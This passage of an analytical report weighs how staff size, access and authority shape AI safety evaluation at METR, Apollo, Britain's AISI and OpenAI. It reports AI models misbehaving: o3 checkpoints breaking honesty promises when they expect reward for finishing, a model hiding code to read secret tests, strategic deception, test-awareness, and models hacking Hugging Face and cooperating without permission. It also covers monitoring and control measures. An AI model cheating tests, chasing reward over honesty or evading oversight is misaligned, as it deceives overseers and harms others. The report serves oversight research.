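A more serious problem is that the best agents now complete most of the tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people eight hours, and an agent completes 80% of them. On the curve above, its horizon is 32 hours if k is 1 and 16 hours if k is 2. The tasks are too short to show which value of k is right, so the estimate depends on an assumption about the curve. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

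Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. If METR added twenty tasks of 40 hours each and paid three people to attempt each one, it would need 2,400 hours of expert time. It could hire contractors for this, so the main constraint would be money rather than permanent staff.

Critics object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and longer tasks would not answer this objection. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas a project that lasts months usually involves other people and changing goals. METR accepts much of this criticism. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not prove that an agent can do an employee's daily job.

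METR returned to the question in November 2026 with a study by 11 contributors. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. AISI, with about four times as many technical staff, had the same difficulty with its cyber ranges that year.

### Apollo's study of reward-seeking

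During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and one that only wants a high score will behave the same way. In July 2026, eight researchers from Apollo and OpenAI published a method for telling the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They changed what models believed about the grader and measured how far the models' behaviour changed to match.

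They took two copies of the same model and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader favours one style of computer code and users favour another. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about. If the first copy then writes in the first style 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the model has a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

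An earlier version of the method had failed. The researchers had used documents to change models' beliefs about one party at a time, and tested this on models they had trained to please a particular party. The results were about the same whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leaders would want it to obey the law. The researchers therefore made the parties' wishes conflict. On short programming tasks, the new version correctly identified whom they had trained each of three models to please.

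They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
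|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The later version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of them, so the documents did not make it less honest. They made it far more honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded, even though they also said that OpenAI's leaders preferred a finished task. This suggests that its good behaviour depended on the expected reward.

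The pattern was similar, though uneven, across 14 coding tests. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, while its choices among those three changed little. The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Training it to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

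Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, and they cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. The o3 results come from a single training run that left out safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. Outsiders can repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b, but only OpenAI can supply the saved versions of o3.

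Eight people were therefore enough to invent a method, find its first failure and produce a result unflattering to one of the two organisations involved. This fits the weak evidence from papers that small teams are good at starting new lines of research. But Apollo could not have done the main experiment alone, however many staff it had, because it needed OpenAI's models.

### The freedom to choose questions

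METR and Apollo can do well with few people partly because they choose which work to leave out. By May 2026 Apollo had made testing its second priority, after research on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. That choice is sensible for a research group, but a government body required to test new models could not make it.

METR says it has limited capacity and may skip a model entirely. Its time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it had not measured. A regulator that relied on METR would have had no time horizon for any of them.

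METR and Apollo also work mainly on loss of control, only one of the systemic risks on the European list, so they cover it well. If all 25 of METR's technical staff work on that area, METR has about twice as many people on it as AISI has on an average area. An official tester would need 200 technical staff to cover eight areas as thoroughly.

Apollo Research has nevertheless tested many models. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 entries in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve are for OpenAI models, three for Anthropic's and one for Meta's. Some contain findings unfavourable to the developer. An early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate Apollo had seen of recognising that it was being tested.

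In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The list doesn't include an explanation. An evaluator that can refuse has less reason to issue a weak assessment, but if it does refuse, someone else has to do the testing.

METR has published unwelcome findings too. Højmark and colleagues cite its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model hid code in its unfinished answers in order to find out what was in the secret tests.

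### Access on the developers' terms

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and little time. They argue that this can make evaluations less rigorous and the conclusions less certain. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so a developer and an evaluator can interpret it very differently.

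Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such testing could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot examine by testing a model from outside.

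Evaluators have begun working inside the leading developers since those companies promised employee-like access in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. If all six employees are technical staff, METR has committed about a quarter of its technical team to one company.

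OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. The staff would examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

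*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms let Apollo report a bad result, though readers may not see all the evidence for it.

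By early December Apollo was complaining that the pilot's limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

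OpenAI says assessors should get what each evaluation needs. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the pilots as a first phase, with procedures for settling disputes and for publication. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but that it has not kept its promise of employee-like access.

Extra staff would not help Apollo see records that OpenAI withholds. But if OpenAI gave Apollo access to everything, the size of the team would soon become the main limit. Six people working for four months provide two person-years of work, far too little to read all the material from a developer's training, testing and internal use of its models.

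Transluce, another of the four groups, took on a smaller task. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. A few people can probably do this well, because they are judging existing tests instead of building and running new ones. Transluce also said its access fell short of the employee-like standard. The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to independent oversight.

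### Whether accreditation would set a minimum size

At present, AI developers either test their own models or choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. It would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

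The proposal is modeled on audits of public companies, which accountants carry out under an independent board that the government oversees. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent. The clearinghouse would stop a developer from picking a friendly auditor. But because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, just as it can decline to share a model with AISI. The auditor would also need a guaranteed right of access, since assigning auditors neutrally is of little use if the company then withholds its records.

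An accreditation scheme could exclude small evaluators without naming a minimum size, for example by requiring security they cannot afford. METR (2026) reported two near misses that year. In March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a large amount of credit, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR investigated with security consultants and increased its spending on security. An organisation of nine people holding the same confidential material would need much the same protection on a smaller budget.

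Assigning auditors to developers could exclude even more small auditors. Suppose a typical assignment takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot did. An organisation of nine could do one, but it would occupy two thirds of the staff for a third of the year. An evaluator with 25 technical staff, like METR, could do two at once and have 13 people left for other work. If accredited auditors had to accept whatever the clearinghouse assigned, few organisations with fewer than a dozen technical staff could safely apply for accreditation.

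The clearinghouse could avoid this by accrediting evaluators for particular kinds of work, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and by letting them limit how many assignments they take. A group of nine might then review other people's tests, as Transluce is doing, while larger groups examined whole training runs. The clearinghouse could also provide secure offices and computers for several small evaluators to share. Without these measures, accreditation would favour large auditing firms, which have staff to spare but may know much less about frontier models than METR or Apollo does.

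## Safety teams inside AI companies

METR and Apollo need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, while the developer's own safety staff can work with one every day. But these staff may have to criticise their employer's products, and the company's executives decide how large their team is and how much computing power and influence it gets.

OpenAI's safety teams have the best-documented history. The most important closure was in 2024, when the company disbanded a team of about 25 people. That team was probably still large enough to do useful work, since METR had 25 technical staff in 2026.

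### The Superalignment team and its promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team's task was to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. People could not reliably supervise such a system, so the team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the work. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train some models to misbehave and check whether it could detect the misbehavior.

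The plan required a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

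The team also never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the rest in the fourth year.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its quarterly budgets gave it far less, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* relays a finding by The New Yorker that the team received 1% to 2%. On the most lenient reading of the promise, OpenAI still had time to make up the difference. Closing the team made this unlikely, although OpenAI could also count other teams' computing power, since the 2023 announcement had said that many teams would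 contribute.

The detailed evidence comes from anonymous sources, and people who leave a company after a dispute may exaggerate. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. Leike, however, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

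### Why OpenAI closed the team

In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. The company soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever never returned to work there. Kahn's sources said his absence left Superalignment without the only member who had enough influence to get it computing power. Five of them said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, while another said the team had been short of it from the start. Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

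The loss of staff therefore followed the team's other troubles. In December 2023 it had published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, and one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had held back more ambitious ideas. Hiring ten more researchers would have left each with a smaller share of the same chips. The team also failed the continuity test despite its size, because about 25 people relied on one colleague to get them resources.

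An article in Lawfare argued that the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they wanted to raise the standard of safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. Lawfare's explanation probably goes too far, since OpenAI continued to assess catastrophic risks from its models. But on either account the company gave long-term research a lower priority, which could explain both the refused chips and the resignations.

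More people left OpenAI in the summer of 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained by August. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo had resigned in April and was counting from outside, but his figure is probably about right, because the article names ten others who had left, which with him accounts for eleven of the fourteen or so departures.

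It is less clear how much of the work stopped. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar research. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. If Kokotajlo was right, fourteen new recruits would have faced the same pressure over what they published.

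### Later closures at OpenAI

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work would go to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed another closure in February 2026. The team's seven members promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone by explaining it to employees and the public, so closing the team probably did little harm to the testing of models. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team a support function, described the closure as routine reorganisation, and said that the members had moved to similar work.

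The dispute over the Preparedness team matters more, because this team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, so the disagreement is mostly about whether those people still form a team.

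| Team | Last reported staff | Closed | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | About 25 | May 2024 | Staff moved elsewhere in the company |
| AGI Readiness | No reliable figure | October 2024 | Some went to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | 7 | Early 2026 | Staff moved to similar work, according to OpenAI |
| Preparedness | No reliable figure | July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leaders for each kind of risk |

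Earlier in July OpenAI had also placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whom it made vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) calls this the second such merger in less than two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company made the change because safety staff needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026).

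Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports three more departures that summer: Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment. OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so it was replacing leaders in many parts of the business. But the safety staff had to adapt to new managers while OpenAI was investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face.

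### Staff numbers at four companies

Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) gives what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

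OpenAI's safety staff almost certainly grew while it was closing teams. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. The 200 safety staff it had in March 2026 would have been more than a quarter of that workforce, while the 25-person Superalignment team would have been about 3%. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI planned by March 2026 to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year. That implies it had a little over 4,000 employees, just under 5% of whom worked on safety. If it reached 8,000 without hiring more safety staff, that share would fall to 2.5%.

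The number of safety staff a company needs also depends on how often it releases models. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and releases a major model every six months. It can spend 100 person-years of safety work on each model. If it releases one every two months, it can spend only 33, and it would need 600 staff to give each model the same attention as before. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra between July and December 2026, which is roughly one release every two months.

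David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned over the company's pace of releases. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI's culture causes it to rush from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. More staff could have given Robinson's colleagues more time for each report, but only if the company didn't respond by releasing models even faster.

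Counts of safety staff depend heavily on who qualifies. The 2025 survey that estimated the field at about 600 technical staff counted 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Its compiler included teams working full-time on technical safety research, estimated some numbers from published research, and acknowledged that the true figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be higher. OpenAI is very unlikely to have grown from 15 safety staff to 200 in about a year, so most of the difference probably comes from Olson's broader definition.

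Anthropic also lost safety staff. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The company was still willing to delay a product for safety reasons, but this doesn't show whether its safety staff could have forced the delay if executives had disagreed.

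EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture* reports that the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index graded eight AI developers' safety practices on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, followed by Google DeepMind, but no company scored above C+, and all eight got a D or worse for their plans to prevent existential catastrophe. Anthropic did about as well as OpenAI with fewer safety staff, at most about 170 by Olson's estimate. This comparison is crude because the index and Olson's estimate come from different months and the grades cover much more than staffing.

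The small size of xAI's safety team is a plausible reason for its weak safety work. Two or three people cannot provide a specialist for each of four risk areas, so they would fail the coverage test however talented they were. xAI also released Grok 4 without any safety documentation, but that was partly a choice, because two people could have written a short account of which tests the company had run and which it had skipped. xAI may also have engineers who work on safety part-time, whom a count of full-time staff would miss.

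### Access and the power to stop work

Company staff can find problems that an outside tester would probably miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks. When employees used it inside the company, it failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI stopped employees from using the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

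But finding a problem early helps little if the warning doesn't reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed early signs of trouble in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. The models then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had enough people to notice the problem, but it lacked clear rules on when to escalate a concern and who could stop the work.

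Computing power was also part of the problem. OpenAI already used AI systems to monitor models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring on this scale uses a lot of computing power, which safety staff have to get from the same executives who allocate it to training.

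After the incident, those executives moved quickly. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and reassigned staff to security and safety. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Altman said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. According to the same interview, training of Astra stopped for two weeks and a larger run remained on hold. Superalignment had failed to get its promised computing power in ten months, while OpenAI's leaders found a good deal of computing power within weeks once they wanted to. But they acted after their models had attacked another company. A request from the safety staff for a delay over a danger that had not yet caused any damage would be a harder test of their authority.

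A written policy could give safety staff that authority. If a model reaches the highest level of risk, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, Fortune (2026) reports. The European AI Act requires developers of frontier models to have such a policy, but Fortune describes OpenAI's framework as a voluntary commitment. Such a rule only helps safety staff if they can decide when a model has reached that level. If the executives in charge of the launch decide, they can avoid a halt by rating the risk one level lower.

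Staff must also feel able to report a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company says an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers say the dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Both could be true, since a company may enforce a reasonable rule and still frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Losing three people out of about 200 is minor, but it would do far more damage if the rest became less willing to report bad news.

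### A small team with authority or a large one without it

A small safety team with authority often achieves more than a large one without it, as Superalignment's history suggests. This depends on how much the small team can find and how often the company ignores the large one.

A small safety team that can delay a release may get more problems fixed than a large team that can only advise. Suppose the small team finds 40% of the serious problems in a new model and can hold up the release until the company has fixed 90% of those. The company then fixes 36% of all the serious problems. If the large team finds 90% but the company acts on only 30% of its findings, the company fixes 27%. The large team would do better than the small one if the company acted on half of its findings, because the company would then fix 45%.

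On the same numbers, the large team should ask for more authority and the small team for more staff. Hiring cannot get the large team above 30% if the company continues to act on three findings in ten, and more authority cannot get the small team above 40%. Before adding staff, a funder or chief executive should therefore find out whether the main problem is too few findings or too little action on them. At OpenAI in 2024 it was probably too little action, at least on computing power. At xAI, where the team had two or three people, it was very likely too few findings.

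Safety teams also need enough staff to exercise their authority. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's automated alerts have gone to researchers and security engineers. For the most serious alerts, the responders must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Keeping one qualified person awake and on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Keeping both a researcher and a security engineer on duty takes about ten, before allowing for holidays or illness. A team of three could not cover every hour, so it might have nobody available to stop a training run when needed, even if it had the formal power to do so.

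A small team with a veto may also use it badly. If the team has no biologist, it can either approve a model whose biological risks it doesn't understand or delay every model that might have such risks. Executives will probably take the veto away after a few unnecessary delays. The team's authority therefore depends partly on having enough specialists to be right most of the time.

### Named teams and dispersed staff

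OpenAI could object that these team sizes don't measure its safety work, because people throughout the company do it. Engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests, secure its computers or monitor its behaviour may not belong to a team with "safety" in its name. The two estimates for OpenAI, 15 and 200, show how much a narrow count can leave out. Chen's case for merging safety with research is also serious. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and changes are expensive, while someone who works alongside the developers can object to a bad training method before they use it.

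However, safety staff who are dispersed across a company are hard to keep on safety work. OpenAI made its 20% promise mainly to one publicly named team, so reporters could ask its staff whether they had received the computing power. If the company promised 20% of its computing power to safety in general today, it could count any project that made a model more reliable, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to show that it had broken the promise. Managers can also move dispersed staff to urgent product work one at a time, without having to announce that they have closed a team.

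Dispersed safety staff are also weaker at handling problems that cross several subjects. Constantin objects that under the new arrangement for preparedness, no single team has the whole picture. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking, models cheating on their tests, and models cooperating without permission, so a specialist in any one of these might have seen only part of the danger. But the incident happened while OpenAI still had its Preparedness team. If nobody passes on a warning, a dedicated team can miss it as easily as dispersed staff can.

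There is also some historical evidence for keeping a separate research group. Goldman notes that several of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers working on the safety of future AGI. Staff who have to fix the next product before launch might never have started that work, because it had no immediate use.

A company could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by leaving its safety specialists among the developers and making one person responsible for all of their work. That person would have to report on every major risk before each launch, including any that nobody had tested, and would need a computing budget that other managers could not take back. Jain could do this job at OpenAI, since the leaders for the main risks already report to her. But WIRED reports that she answers to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. This may help Jain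 get computing power, which Superalignment struggled to get without Sutskever. It also means that when a safety test would delay a training run, the executive who chooses between them is responsible for both.

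## What headcount explains across the cases

Four teams in the six AI cases had roughly 20 to 25 technical staff at some stage, and they fared very differently. AISI began testing unreleased models with 23 researchers. METR, which now has 25 technical staff, has published findings on dozens of models. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team of about 25 within a year. The European AI Office's safety unit, where more than half of about 40 staff have technical backgrounds, had sent out questions by November 2026 but had apparently not evaluated a model. Headcount can't explain these differences, but it better explains what changed when AISI grew to more than 100 technical staff.

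### Six cases and five tests

The table shortens the names of the five tests to checking, timing, coverage, continuity and reporting. The verdicts are judgements based on public records. "Unproven" means a team has not faced the test yet, or has left no public record of how it did.

| Case | Technical staff | Remit | Main outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Over 100 | Frontier-model risks in about eight areas | Over 30 models tested by the end of 2025; Inspect; cyber ranges | Passed: coverage, continuity. Mixed: checking, timing, reporting |
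| American center | Unpublished; the budget pays for about 22 staff of all kinds | Seventeen tasks, including national security tests | Reports on Chinese models; guides for testers | Passed: checking, timing. Mixed: coverage, continuity. Failed: reporting on American models |
| European AI Office | Over half of a safety unit of about 40 | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models | Requests for information | Failed: timing of its early guidance. Unproven: the other four |
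| Smaller national institutes | No reliable figures; Japan had about 30 staff of all kinds | Mostly languages, test methods and guidance | Joint tests; free test software | Passed: checking. Mixed: coverage. Unproven: timing, continuity, reporting |
| METR and Apollo | 25 at METR; no full count for Apollo | Loss of control and scheming | Time horizons; risk assessments; entries in system cards | Passed: checking, coverage. Mixed: timing, reporting. Unproven: continuity |
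| Company safety teams | About 25 in Superalignment; two or three safety staff at xAI; about 200 at OpenAI on a broad count | All serious risks from the company's models | Launch reports; internal monitoring | Passed: coverage at OpenAI. Mixed: reporting. Failed: coverage at xAI, continuity in Superalignment, timing before the Hugging Face break-in. Unproven: checking |

No team clearly passes all five tests, so the table cannot show the size at which a team becomes credible. Of the five tests, coverage follows headcount most closely. Two or three people at xAI could not cover the main risks, while AISI added whole research areas as it grew. METR and Apollo pass this one with far fewer people than AISI because they chose a narrow remit.

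How much an evaluation team can report doesn't depend on its headcount. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A larger team would have faced the same redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether a finding depended on them.

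Access can also change while a team stays the same size. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites reports that the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. According to its *Blog*, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra during the gap, so it could still work on models it already had.

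### A floor set by the remit

The first part of a simple staffing model concerns specialist cover. It assumes that a team has separate specialists for each of four risk areas, and that each specialist has a 25% chance of leaving during the year and not being replaced. These inputs are illustrative, and none of the six cases has published a departure rate. A similar calculation in the opening section used 20%, so the risks here are somewhat higher.

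If departures are independent, the chance that at least one area loses everyone is

P = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ʳ

where q is the chance that a specialist leaves, n is the number of specialists in each area and r is the number of areas. With one specialist per area, P is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. With two, both must leave to empty an area, which has a chance of 0.25², or 6.25%, and P is 1 − 0.9375⁴, or 23%. With three it is 6%.

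An area with one remaining specialist still has someone to do the work, but no second person to check the results. The last column of the next table gives the chance that at least one area ends the year with fewer than two specialists.

| Specialists per area | Specialists in the team | At least one area empty | At least one area with fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 68% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 23% | 90% |
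| 3 | 12 | 6% | 49% |
| 4 | 16 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.4% | 6% |

A funder who accepts a 6% yearly risk of an area having no specialist needs 12 specialists. A funder who also wants a second person in every area to check the work needs 20 for the same level of risk. Someone who knows both biology and chemistry could lower these numbers, but that person's departure would weaken both areas.

The risk is higher when specialists leave together, because extra specialists protect an area only if some of them stay when others go. Suppose each area has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing its whole group at once, and other departures are rare enough to keep the average departure rate at 25%. With three specialists per area, the risk that at least one area is left empty is 22%, compared with 6% if they leave independently. With ten per area, it is still 19%. Written methods that a newcomer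 can follow and an agreement with another institute to lend a specialist would give better protection.

AISI's experience suggests that leadership changes can cluster. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that AISI's founding director was promoted soon after Jade Leung, its technology chief, took a second job as the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and AISI's *Careers* page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. A team of twelve would have far fewer people able to take over after the same changes.

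### A need that grows with releases

The second part of the model concerns workload. If a test takes 48 person-weeks and each person works 44 weeks a year, the number of people needed is

staff = models per year × 48 / 44.

Twelve models a year need about 13 people, and 24 need about 26.

The 44 weeks come from AISI's terms of employment. Staff get at least 25 days of leave, eight public holidays, three days for volunteering and five for learning, which leaves just under 44 working weeks a year before any illness. The 48 person-weeks are illustrative and equal twelve people working for four weeks. Four weeks is 20 business days, an appropriate period for most evaluations under the European code of practice.

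The true figure could be much higher. AISI tested perhaps fifteen models in the thirteen months to December 2025, and may have averaged 75 technical staff over that period. If the staff had only tested models, each model would have taken about 240 person-weeks, five times the figure used here. They also did a great deal of research, so each test took less work than that, but how much less is unknown.

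The two parts of the model overlap, since the specialists who provide cover also run the tests. A team therefore needs the larger of the two numbers, not their sum, plus people to handle contracts, security and machines. Twelve specialists can test eleven models a year. If developers release only two, the team still needs all twelve to cover its remit. If they release 24, it needs 26 for the same remit. Four more risk areas would double the minimum to 24 and probably nearly double the work on each model.

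Yearly averages don't show the problem of short deadlines. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside evaluators have had with models before release. Claude Opus 4.6 searched published documents for these durations, and miclchen spot-checked the results. METR had three weeks for its work on GPT-5 but seven days with GPT-4.5. AISI had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The list includes only models with a published duration, so typical access may be longer or shorter.

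A test of 48 person-weeks takes 240 person-days. Finishing it in three days would take more than 80 people, because each of them would have to spend some of that time learning how the new model behaves. The 13 people who can handle twelve models a year could do about a sixth of the test in three days, while twelve people could do all of it in 20 working days. A developer that gives a small team of evaluators four weeks instead of three days therefore helps it more than most funders could.

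### Contractors, shared software and developers' tests

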